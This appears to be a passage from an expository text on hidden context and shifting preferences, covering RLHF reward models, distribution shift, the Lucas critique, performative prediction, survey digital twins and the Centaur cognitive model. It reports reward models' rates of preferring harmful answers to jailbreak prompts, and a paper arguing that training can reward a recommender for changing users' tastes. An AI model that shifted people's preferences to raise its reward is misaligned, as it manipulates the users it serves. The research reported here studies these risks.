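Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model ranks answers by their Borda counts, or average win rates, if it can assign any scores and is fitted to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. Fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer that wins more often on average gets the higher score.

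With three or more answers, pooling raters can make the order of two answers depend on whether a third is included. Suppose 55% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats B in 55% of comparisons and also beats C in 55%. B beats A in 45% but beats C every time. A therefore wins 55% of the time on average and B wins 72.5%, so the reward model ranks B first. Without C in the data, it would rank A first. Adding C reverses the order of A and B even though every rater has a fixed ranking and nobody puts C above B. The apparent context effect in the scores comes entirely from pooling the raters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count, which can reject an option that would beat every other option head to head.

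RLHF scores still follow the order of average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer's benefit, independently for each answer. Average benefit isn't always the right goal, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, developers have only a sparse sample of comparisons and need a reward model that generalises across prompts, so real scores only approximate the Borda count.

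### Detecting the hidden context, or recording it

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range is a sign that something unrecorded affects how people judge the answer. To test this, they used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some raters were told to pick the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The reward model's data didn't include which instruction each rater had followed, so the instruction was hidden context.

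In one version of the method, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the estimated variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness data and 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when it was trained on both. The method therefore detected that something was missing without any input identifying what it was.

The mixture affected reward models' performance on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of the jailbreaks when trained on the harmlessness data, 52.4% when trained on the helpfulness data, and 25.1% when trained on both. But the model trained on the harmlessness data was no better than chance at picking out helpful answers to harmless prompts.

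Estimating a range of scores didn't reduce this by itself. In the version that eventually did best, the rate was 32.1%, worse than the ordinary model's. It fell to 13.4% when the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range, so that an answer some raters would hate got a low score. Its accuracy on helpfulness was then 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. This is a good result for caution, but it doesn't recover the missing context. In the example with answers A and B, the method could show that raters disagree, but not that B is worth 10 to the people who prefer it.

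*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) instead treats the preferences of different groups as separate goals, and looks for models that can't be improved for one group without getting worse for another. This avoids ignoring a minority by accident. But a model that gives A and a model that gives B would both qualify, so someone would still have to choose between them.

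Other researchers have tried to get more information from each rater. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains a single model to infer a new person's preferences from a few of their comparisons, which requires keeping each person's comparisons together. It assumes that people's picks are partly random, as in the simplest choice model. Someone who prefers an answer by 1 point picks it 73% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 10 points picks it almost always, so a person's consistency reveals how much they care. That inference is risky if some comparisons are easier than others, because people were also more consistent in the easier games that Zhu and colleagues studied. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue that comparing two answers at a time isn't enough when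 raters differ in unrecorded ways, and that developers need preferences among three answers.

Knowing who the rater is won't help if the rater has no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some picks reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak ones that depend on the context of the question, and some reflect no preference at all. It also argues that developers can't yet tell them apart. This applies the constructive view of preference to raters, who may form a different opinion if the answers or the instructions change.

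*PrivacyAlign* (2026) records much more of the reasoning behind each choice. Its raters compare answers that may reveal sensitive information. They also mark whether each answer leaks something private or omits something the task needs, describe what it leaked or omitted, and explain their choice in their own words. One of its two scoring methods uses these notes to judge new answers to the same prompt. For prompts that nobody has annotated, the other method uses a reward model trained on the notes from earlier prompts.

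## What happens to a model when people or circumstances change after its data were collected?

A fuller record, even one that includes people's reasons, describes only the past. People and circumstances keep changing after the last entry, and the error of a model that isn't updated depends on how they change.

| Change | Example | Error of a model that nobody updates |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden shock | A lockdown closes most workplaces | Jumps within days, and may fall again if old habits return |
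| Slow drift | Everyday norms shift over twenty years | Grows gradually |
| Recurring change | People use more heating in winter | Rises and falls on a schedule, if the model ignores the season |
| Change caused by the model | Drivers avoid a road after an app predicts a jam | Often changes when a new version comes into use |

These patterns can be hard to tell apart at first. If a model's error grows from September to December, the cause may be slow drift or a seasonal change that its training data didn't cover.

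### The pandemic in the electricity records

Electricity demand depends on millions of people's decisions about when to get up, cook and go to work. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, fitted a model to French demand from 2012 to August 2019. The model predicted demand from temperature, the day of the week, recent demand and the time of year. Including the time of year lets the model learn changes that recur annually, but this requires at least a full year of data.

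Obst and colleagues also built versions that kept adjusting to new data. One gives each past day a weight of exp(–μ × age in days). If μ were 0.05, a day two weeks ago would count half as much as today, and a day three months ago would count about 1% as much. A larger μ makes the model react faster, but a few unusual days can then skew its predictions.

The table shows the average error of several versions as a percentage of demand. France's lockdown began on 17 March 2020, though people had already changed their behaviour the day before.

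| Model | September to 15 March | First month of lockdown | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Adjusts steadily | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Adjusts steadily, with a break on 16 March | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Copies the change seen in Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |

Before the lockdown, steadily adjusting the model reduced its error by only 0.13 points, so gradual change added little error over those months. The lockdown then more than tripled the error of the fixed model, which kept predicting ordinary working days even as weekday demand began to resemble Saturday demand.

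Obst and colleagues knew that something had happened, so they manually increased the uncertainty assigned to the best single model's old weights by a large amount on 16 March. This gave new data more influence on the model from that day.

Italy had locked down a week before France. Adjusting the French model to match the change in Italian electricity demand reduced the typical error on the first two days from 3,005 megawatts to 1,984, before there was any French lockdown data. But Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand, and by the second period the adjusted model did much worse than the fixed model.

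*Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) reports that electricity demand forecasts for California were 1.28% too high in April 2019 and 5.39% too high in April 2020. Germany's forecasts went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high over the same period. The pandemic shifted the errors in the same direction in both places, but in Germany the shift happened to offset an existing underestimate.

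Recording more context also helped. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) found that adding data on people's movements could improve forecasts of electricity demand during lockdowns by nearly 25% to 40%. Movement data show how much people actually changed their routines, which lockdown dates alone do not. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) found the drop in French and German demand hard to capture even after giving a model the lockdown dates in retrospect.

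### Shopping and fraud in 2020

The grocery delivery company Instacart uses a model to predict whether an item will be in stock when a worker reaches the shop. In March 2020 customers began stockpiling toilet paper, hand sanitiser and eggs. Vanian (2020) reports in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that the company's accuracy measure for these predictions fell from 93% to 61%.

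Instacart's engineers had been training the model on several weeks of data, and they cut this to at most ten days. If shoppers had changed their habits five days earlier, the new habits would make up half of a ten-day record but only a sixth of a thirty-day one. However, the ten-day record would have a third as much data, so its margins of error would be about 1.7 times as wide. The engineers also updated the predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and by June the measure had recovered to about 85%.

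Fraud detection had a similar problem, because it often relies on spotting unusual purchases. According to *New Behaviors Derail Old Training*, surges in sales of power tools and gardening supplies used to trigger alerts in Featurespace's software. When people stuck at home began buying these things in large numbers, the company revised its models to treat the surges as normal.

### The Lucas critique

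People also change their behaviour when their expectations of the future change, which a new policy can cause. A model fitted under the old policy may then be wrong about the new one, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that economic models summarise people's decision rules, which people choose to suit the conditions they expect. A change in policy therefore changes both the rules and the model needed to describe them.

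One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit that refunds part of the price of new machinery. Suppose a machine costs $100 and, using Lucas's rates, loses 15% of its value each year, while the firm pays 14% a year for its capital. After a year, the machine is worth 85% of whatever a new one then costs.

| Credit this year | Credit expected next year | Price plus a year's interest | Value after a year | Cost of a year's use |
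|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $114.00 | $85.00 | $29.00 |
| 10% | 10% | $102.60 | $76.50 | $26.10 |
| 10% | None | $102.60 | $85.00 | $17.60 |

A tax credit that firms expect to last lowers the cost of using a machine for a year by $2.90. A credit they expect to end soon lowers it by $11.40, because the machine they buy at a discount now will be worth more once the credit ends. In Lucas's model, the effect on investment is proportional to these savings.

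Lucas then considered a credit that is off for five years on average and on for one. Firms put off investing in the years without a credit while they wait for the next one, so switching it on has about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent credit. In the extreme case, where the credit came and went every other year, it would have about 7 times the effect. Lucas expected somewhat smaller ratios if firms took longer to adjust. But the leading forecasts of the time implicitly treated every credit as permanent, so their estimates of a temporary credit's effect could have been several times too low.

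The records would show a 10% credit in both cases, but not how long firms expected it to last, so that expectation is a kind of hidden context. Collecting more data under the old policy wouldn't help if firms had the same expectation throughout.

Lucas applied the same reasoning to inflation. Suppose firms produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected. If inflation averages 2%, a year of 4% surprises them and output rises. A government might read this as a stable trade-off and aim for 4% every year, but firms would come to expect 4% and the extra output would disappear. Keynesian economists later questioned whether his critique explained why inflation and unemployment both rose in the 1970s.

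Lucas accepted that short-term forecasts usually work, partly because forecasters keep refitting their models to recent data. He also thought that economists could predict the effects of a policy that follows a stable rule that people understand. Forecasting how people will respond to a series of unannounced, improvised decisions is much harder, because nobody knows what they will come to expect.

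### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

A model can also change people's behaviour if they see its predictions or someone acts on them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model predicts that an applicant may not repay a loan. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters. Ordinary training assumes that the cases and responses come from one fixed distribution, D. In performative prediction they come from D(θ), the distribution that results when the model with parameters θ is in use. A stable point is a model that best fits the data it produces:

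θ_S = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ_S)

The loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction, such as squared error. If a modeller retrains a stable model on the data it has produced, the parameters stay the same.

Suppose a canteen has a screen that shows the predicted share of customers who will buy soup, and that customers like to buy what is popular:

actual share = 0.2 + 0.6 × predicted share

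The screen first shows a forecast that 20% will buy soup, and 32% do. The canteen retrains the model, so the screen shows 32%, and 39% buy soup. After the next update it shows 39%, and 44% buy soup. The error shrinks from 12 points to about 7 and then to about 4. The forecast settles at 50%, where it matches the share who buy soup, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

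ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data can move when θ changes by one unit, γ is the least upward curvature of the loss around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. For the squared error in the canteen, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1, and it is 0.6.

Forecasts can also discourage the behavior they predict. Suppose the share of drivers who take a bridge is 1.1 minus 1.2 times the predicted share, at least for predictions near a half. A prediction of 50% would be stable. But if the first prediction is 40%, then 62% of drivers take the bridge. Retraining raises the prediction to 62%, and only 36% take it. Retraining again lowers the prediction to 36%, and 67% take it. The swings get wider because ε is now 1.2, which is above 1.

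Moving only halfway towards each new result would fix this, because the predictions would go from 40% to 51%, then almost exactly to 50%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a related remedy, a penalty to prevent large jumps between versions of the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that learn continuously from new data also converges to stability.

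Sometimes no stable point exists. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a prediction of at least one half makes the outcome 0 and a lower prediction makes it 1, so with repeated retraining the model's prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

A stable model can still predict poorly. If we count a soup purchase as 1 and any other choice as 0, the canteen's 50% forecast is off by 0.5 for every customer, so its average squared error is 0.25. If the screen showed 0% instead, 20% of customers would buy soup and the average squared error would be 0.20. Retraining has led to the forecast with the largest average squared error of all possible forecasts. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that this can happen even when the condition for convergence holds. However, when people react only weakly to the forecast, the stable point is close to the best one.

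Displaying a forecast that nobody will buy soup, the canteen's other option, isn't attractive either. The forecast is plainly wrong about how many people will buy soup, and its squared error is lower only because it makes customers more predictable. A modeller who only tries to minimise error therefore has a reason to influence people as well as to understand them.

The canteen could find out whether the screen is changing sales by turning it off on randomly chosen days. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) deals with the harder problem of detecting such influence from a stream of data. Most of this work is theory and simulation. Perdomo and colleagues, for instance, tested retraining on real credit records but simulated how applicants would react.

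### When a system changes what people want

The soup forecast might not change anyone's tastes, because customers may just take popularity as a sign that the soup is good that day. A recommender system, which chooses what to show someone based on their past choices, could change tastes if people come to like what they often see.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) presents a formal model of changing preferences. The standard model of a decision-making system has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and a single reward function that scores the results. The new model has a reward function for each set of preferences the person might have, and the system's actions can change which preferences the person has.

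A hypothetical viewer gets 5 points of enjoyment from a month of documentaries and 3 from a month of short clips. After a month of clips, the viewer's tastes change, and a month of clips becomes worth 8 points and a month of documentaries 2. A year of documentaries would score 12 × 5 = 60. A year of clips would score 3 + 11 × 8 = 91 if each month is scored by the viewer's tastes at the time, but 12 × 3 = 36 by the viewer's original tastes.

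A developer who trains the system on the viewer's satisfaction over the whole year would therefore reward it for changing the viewer's tastes. The 2024 paper argues that existing training methods can encourage this kind of questionable influence. We can't tell from the mathematics alone whether the change was bad, since the viewer would now call the clips an improvement. People also choose to acquire new tastes, for example by taking a course in music.

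It is plausible that recommendations change people's tastes, but the case rests mostly on theory. Perdomo and colleagues include this effect among their examples but don't measure it. Evidence that people construct some preferences as they choose makes it more believable, though a choice that changes with the available options doesn't necessarily mean a lasting change in taste. Viewing records can't settle the question either, because someone who watches more clips each month may have come to like them more, been offered little else, or liked them all along and only now found them. A better test would randomly assign people to different recommenders for several months, then offer everyone the same free choice outside the app.

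### Simulated opinion after the training cutoff

A language model's training text ends at a date called its training cutoff. Pollsters have tested whether models can estimate current opinion after that date, often using digital twins, which are language models that receive facts about one real person and answer as that person would. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how Pew used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to make twins of people in its survey panel. It then repeated three surveys from early 2026 with the twins, close to the original dates.

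Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports that AI-simulated survey results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions. In the real surveys, 25% of adults had heard a lot about data centers, compared with 3% of the simulated respondents. Similarly, 38% of adults said it was acceptable for immigration officers to wear face coverings, compared with 17% of the simulated respondents.

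President Trump's approval rating was a good test of whether the twins could track change.

| Approve of Trump's performance | People, January | Twins, January | People, April | Twins, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 46% | 34% | 46% |
| Republicans and leaners | 72% | 88% | 69% | 88% |
| Democrats and leaners | 6% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that real approval had last been about that high in February 2025, at 47%. The twins' answers therefore seem to have been about a year out of date. But even in February 2025, only 84% of Republicans approved, compared with 88% of Republican twins, so old information can't be the whole explanation. The model may also have exaggerated how loyal partisans are. Pew found that the twins were especially unreliable about circumstances that had developed after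 the cutoff, but they were unreliable about other things too.

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns came closer on Trump's approval, within 2.1 points of a real poll. Their twins were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They did the study for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the answer, but the weakness on newer questions fits Pew's results.

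A simulated panel can even show change where there is none. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared pairs of answers to the same question. Real people who answered twice, ten days apart, moved to the other side of the scale in 8.1% of cases. The usual ways of simulating people with one language model produced switches in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases. The paper's own method, which gives each simulated person underlying leanings, reduced this to 7.4%. Random switches can cancel out in the total, so a panel of unstable individuals can still miss a real shift in average opinion.

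### What search, documents and retraining can repair

Search and supplied documents give a language model facts from after its cutoff, such as a new law or a rise in electricity prices, but they don't show how much people care. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) analysed predictions that language models made almost daily during the 2024 US presidential election. All nine versions they could compare overestimated how favourably voters saw Kamala Harris, typically by 10 to 15 points relative to polls. Versions with internet access were not consistently more accurate.

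Those models are now old, and the prompts asked how voters would answer after the election, while the polls measured opinion during the campaign. Newer models may use search results better. If a search finds a recent poll on the same question, a model can repeat its result, which is useful but still depends on someone having surveyed people.

Retraining can correct for a change in behaviour once there are enough records of people behaving in the new way. It can't help on the first day of a lockdown, or show how firms will respond to a kind of tax credit that no government has tried. Retraining only on recent data also leaves out useful information, since ten days of grocery orders in June contain nothing about how people shop before Christmas.

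## Do models trained on many experiments predict choices in new ones?

Modellers often want to train a model once and then use it where they have no data yet. Their success depends on transfer, which is how well a model trained in one setting predicts choices in another. The new setting may have different people, options or tasks, and a model can predict well after one of these changes but not another.

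### From the laboratory to the internet

Gambles are a good first case because a few numbers describe every problem and researchers have collected choices in several settings. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compared two datasets. CPC15, the laboratory data from the 2015 prediction competition, records choices between gambles by 446 students at two Israeli universities. The other dataset, choices13k, records choices by American workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk. Its designers matched the laboratory experiment's screens and structure as closely as they could.

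Thomas and colleagues rebuilt Bourgin and colleagues' network, including its pretraining on BEAST, and trained one version on each collection. They tested each version on held-out problems from both collections. The table gives the mean squared error times 100. On this scale, a prediction that is off from the true share of choices by 10 percentage points scores 1, and one that is off by 20 points scores 4.

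| Model | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on laboratory choices | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| BEAST, fitted to laboratory choices | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Network trained on online choices | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Laboratory network with added noise | 1.43 | 1.53 |

The laboratory network's typical error grew from about 7 percentage points to 17 when it predicted the online choices. The network did well on laboratory problems it had never seen, so memorisation doesn't explain the larger error. The network's flexibility doesn't explain it either, because BEAST, which has only a few adjustable parameters, did almost as badly online.

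Few problems appear in both collections, so Thomas and colleagues couldn't compare people's answers to the same problem. Instead they gave the same problems to two networks, one trained on each collection, and looked for features of the problems that were associated with large differences between the networks' predictions. The predictions differed most when one gamble was clearly better than the other.

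The clearest such case is stochastic dominance, in which one gamble is at least as likely as the other to pay any given amount or more, and for some amounts is more likely. In one example, gamble A pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%. Gamble B pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%. A has a 95% chance of paying at least $14, against 90% for B, and a 90% chance of paying $96, against 85% for B. B is never more likely than A to pay at least a given amount. In 95% of problems like this, people chose the better gamble between 84% and 100% of the time in the laboratory, and between 62% and 97% of the time online.

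The online choices were closer to an even split, as they would be if more of them were random. Thomas and colleagues therefore added two kinds of noise to the laboratory network's predictions. They assumed that 27.6% of online participants guessed, and that the rest chose like the students but less consistently. To model the inconsistency, they multiplied the log-odds of each prediction, ln(p / (1 – p)), by 0.62. If p′ is the probability after that step, then

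predicted online share = 0.276 × 0.5 + 0.724 × p′

Suppose the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose a gamble. The log-odds shrink from 2.94 to about 1.83, so p′ is 86%. Mixing in the guessers lowers the prediction to 76%. A prediction of 50% would not change.

These two numbers cut the error on the online choices from 2.77 to 1.53, more than half of the way to the error of a network trained on those choices. But they raised the error on the laboratory choices from 0.53 to 1.43. So no single amount of noise suits both settings, and where researchers collect their data is part of the context a model has to represent.

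However, Thomas and colleagues estimated both numbers from choices13k, so the noise model describes the difference between the two settings and couldn't have predicted it. A modeller moving to a third setting would need some choices from that setting to measure how noisy they are.

It is also unclear what made the online choices noisier. The students faced each problem 25 times and earned an average of 45 shekels. The online workers faced each problem 10 times, for 75 cents plus a bonus. Differences in practice, pay and participants could each have contributed, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which online workers passed an attention check more often than laboratory participants did, so it would be unfair to assume that online workers are simply careless.

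### New people or new gambles?

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models trained on some groups of participants predict the responses of others, using 44 groups from 14 papers. Each participant had been shown some lotteries and had stated, for each one, the sure amount of money they considered as good as the lottery, called its certainty equivalent. The models had to predict these amounts.

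One model was cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory in which people respond to distorted versions of the prizes and their probabilities. For a lottery with two prizes, it weights the value of one prize by w(p) and the value of the other by 1 – w(p), where p is the first prize's probability and

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 – p)^γ)

For example, if δ is 1 and γ is 0.5, a 10% chance counts as if it were 25%. The model has four adjustable numbers, two for w and two for how people value money.

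A more flexible alternative was the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree uses yes/no questions, such as whether the larger prize is above $50, to sort lotteries into groups, and predicts one amount for each group. The random forest has no built-in assumptions about how people treat money or probability.

When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested both models on the same group of people, the random forest had a lower error in 38 of the 44 groups, but prospect theory's error was only 6% higher on average. A modeller who looked only at these results would probably choose the random forest.

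They then trained each model on one group and tested it on another. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they divided the error by a benchmark:

normalised transfer error = error on the new group / lowest error of any method fitted to the new group itself

A value of 1 means that training on other people did not increase the error. For prospect theory, the middle 90% of values ran from 1.02 to 2.62, and for the random forest they ran from 1.02 to 6.42. If the best possible error for a group was $10, prospect theory's error would rarely exceed $26, but the random forest's could reach $64. Both models sometimes transferred almost perfectly, but the random forest's bad cases were much worse. This difference shrank when the models learned from three groups instead of one.

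The groups differed both in who took part and in which lotteries they saw. To separate the two, Andrews and colleagues repeated the test with 30 groups from a single study in 30 countries. Of these groups, 29 had valued the same 27 lotteries, and the other had valued 23 of them. The ranges of raw transfer error were now indistinguishable across the methods. The ranges of normalised error still differed, but much less than before.

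The random forest's main weakness was covariate shift. It predicted new people's answers to lotteries it had seen in training about as well as prospect theory did, but its predictions for unfamiliar lotteries were sometimes far off.

An example from the paper shows why. Suppose the only training record is a person who values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree trained on that record predicts $3 for every lottery. A simple economic model fits the same record by assuming that each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. If another group values the same lottery at $4, both models are wrong by $1. But if a new lottery pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11, the economic model predicts just under $11, while the tree still predicts $3, which is less than the lottery's worst prize.

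A theory is useful here because it describes how one lottery relates to another. It is much less informative about how people differ between settings, which would explain why BEAST did so poorly on the online choices. People's responses had changed online, and assumptions about how people treat money or probability would not have let a modeller predict how many online workers would guess.

### One model for 160 experiments

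A model built for lotteries can't predict how someone will explore an unfamiliar game or divide money with a stranger, because those tasks have different inputs. Written language can describe all of them, so Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained one model, Centaur, on transcripts from 160 psychological experiments. Each transcript covers one person's session and includes the instructions, what the person saw, and what they chose. The collection, called Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people.

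Centaur is built on Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues left those parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained only the new parameters, and only to predict the human choices in the transcripts, not the text of the instructions.

The table shows the typical probability, again a geometric mean, that each model gave to what the person did. The cognitive models are existing psychological theories, each designed for a particular kind of task.

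| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in known experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| New task structure | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| New domain | 19% | 15% | – |

For the first test, Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants in each experiment. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments they compared. The other tests used experiments that weren't in Psych-101.

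The test with a new cover story used the two-step task, in which a first choice affects which options the person gets next. Participants in Psych-101 choose spaceships that travel to planets in search of treasure, while those in the test chose magic carpets. The underlying task was the same, so this mainly tested whether different nouns would make the model's predictions worse.

In the game with the new structure, people chose repeatedly among three options with unknown rewards. Psych-101 contains similar games with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The cognitive model scored low partly because Binz and colleagues fitted its parameters to a two-option game and applied them unchanged to the three-option one.

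The new domain was logical reasoning, tested with questions based on the American law school admission test. Psych-101 contains problems about probability and cause but none about logic. Centaur also improved on Llama in this test, though there was no cognitive model for comparison. Binz and colleagues tried six other kinds of experiment outside the training data, including moral decisions and economic games. They report that Centaur predicted people well in all of them, while smaller models and models without the tuning were less consistent.

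These tests are harder than predicting the choices of held-out people, and Centaur did well on them. They also cover several of the changes that matter for context, since a cover story is a form of wording and the number of options is part of the choice set. But Binz and colleagues tested only how well the model predicted choices within each new version, not whether it could predict how behaviour would change from the old version to the new one.

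### Does Centaur use the instructions?

Centaur predicts each choice after reading the person's earlier choices, which can reveal a lot. Suppose half the participants in an experiment press the left button 80% of the time, and the other half press the right button equally often. A model that treats everyone alike gives each press a probability of 50%. A model that has read someone's first twenty presses can usually identify which button they favour. If it then gives that button 80%, its typical probability for the actual choices is 61%. A model can make this 11-point gain without any information about the task, and the gain is larger than Centaur's 7-point lead over the cognitive models on new people.

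*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models to the history of choices, and reports that Centaur beats them even when nothing in its input describes the task. Many of the cognitive models also learn from earlier outcomes, but Binz and colleagues gave each model one set of parameters for all participants, so it was less able to adapt to an individual's habits.

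In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested Centaur on four tasks after removing the instructions, removing the description of what happened during the task, or replacing the instructions with misleading ones. Centaur still generally predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical cues in the data and doesn't really understand the instructions.

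Centaur's predictions were generally better with the original text, so the experiment doesn't show that it ignores the instructions altogether. It does show that outperforming a cognitive model is poor evidence of understanding the task. If an AI model can do so without the instructions, we can't tell from its success how much it uses them when they are included. This is a serious problem for predicting behaviour in a new context, since a new experiment often differs from an old one mainly in what participants are told.

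A stricter test has the model produce a whole session by itself, using its own earlier choices as input instead of a person's. Musslick (2025) explains that a model can predict each response well from past ones and still behave implausibly when it acts alone. Binz and colleagues ran this test on three kinds of experiment. In a game where people choose between two options to earn points, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, and the model explored uncertain options about as much as people did. Copying a participant's habits can't explain this result, because the model had no participant's choices to draw on. But games of this kind were in the training data, so the result doesn't show how Centaur would respond to unfamiliar instructions.

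Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, question whether Centaur's tuning was needed. They gave other language models information about the structure of the two-step task, without training them on people's choices in it. Some of these models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant.

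Binz and many of the same researchers have since assembled a larger collection, Psych-201, with about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used it to test Centaur on tasks outside its training data. The tuning again improved Centaur's predictions, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. The uncertainty range is about 0.08 to 0.48, so the benefit is probably real but may be small.

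This answers the concern that Centaur only works on experiments it has seen. It doesn't show whether the model uses the instructions, because a tendency such as repeating the previous choice could also carry over between experiments. A better test would change only one instruction in a transcript, in a way known to change what people do, such as telling them to lose points instead of winning them.

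Psych-201 also shows that language models become worse at predicting what people do in experiments when developers tune them to follow instructions or reason step by step. In the Qwen family, the decline from instruction tuning grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the versions without such tuning kept improving. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers removes some of the human biases the models had learned from text. Adding facts about the participant, such as age, nationality and education, made almost no difference to predictions of that person's choices.

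### Prediction without explanation

Some critics would object to Centaur even if it predicted every experiment perfectly. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of the mind must propose mechanisms, and that these rule out some behaviour. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows memories to become more available as time passes. Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if it were trained on data that showed it, so its success doesn't explain why people forget.

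Binz and colleagues checked whether Centaur would predict any behavior it was given, not just people's. In a set of economic games, it predicted people's responses with 64% accuracy, but only 35% for an artificial player with similar overall statistics. This shows that the trained model is specific to human behavior. It doesn't address Orr and colleagues' point, which is about what the same method could have learned from other data.

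Other tests have found behaviour that no person would produce. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Science (2025) reports that critics pointed out that it recalled too many digits and responded faster than people can. People soon lose track of a long string of digits, but a language model still has all of them in its input. People's limits affect their choices, so a model without those limits may predict wrongly where they matter and the training data don't show their effect.

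Orr and colleagues also note that people and Centaur didn't do exactly the same experiments. Participants may have watched images flash up and had to respond within a time limit, while Centaur read a text description afterwards. Nobody has given people the text versions to see whether they would choose the same way. Anything about the original experiment that the text leaves out is hidden context for the model.

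In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, Orr and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that Centaur performs one task rather than 160. In every experiment, it takes the beginning of a story about a participant and predicts how the story continues. They accept that it may become increasingly accurate at this, but deny that this leads to a general theory of the mind, because the procedure is the same whether the story is about memory or money.

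This objection matters less to someone who only needs forecasts, but mechanisms also affect whether a model's predictions carry over to new situations, as the lottery with a 10% chance of $20 showed. A model can extend its predictions to cases outside the data if it has learned the right relation between one situation and another, but it may fail there if it has only learned a pattern that happens to fit the data.

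Binz and colleagues argue that Centaur, though opaque, can help researchers find explanations. They illustrate this with an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Using the data, a language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. The researchers turned this into a formula and scored it with the Akaike information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable number. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, where lower is better.

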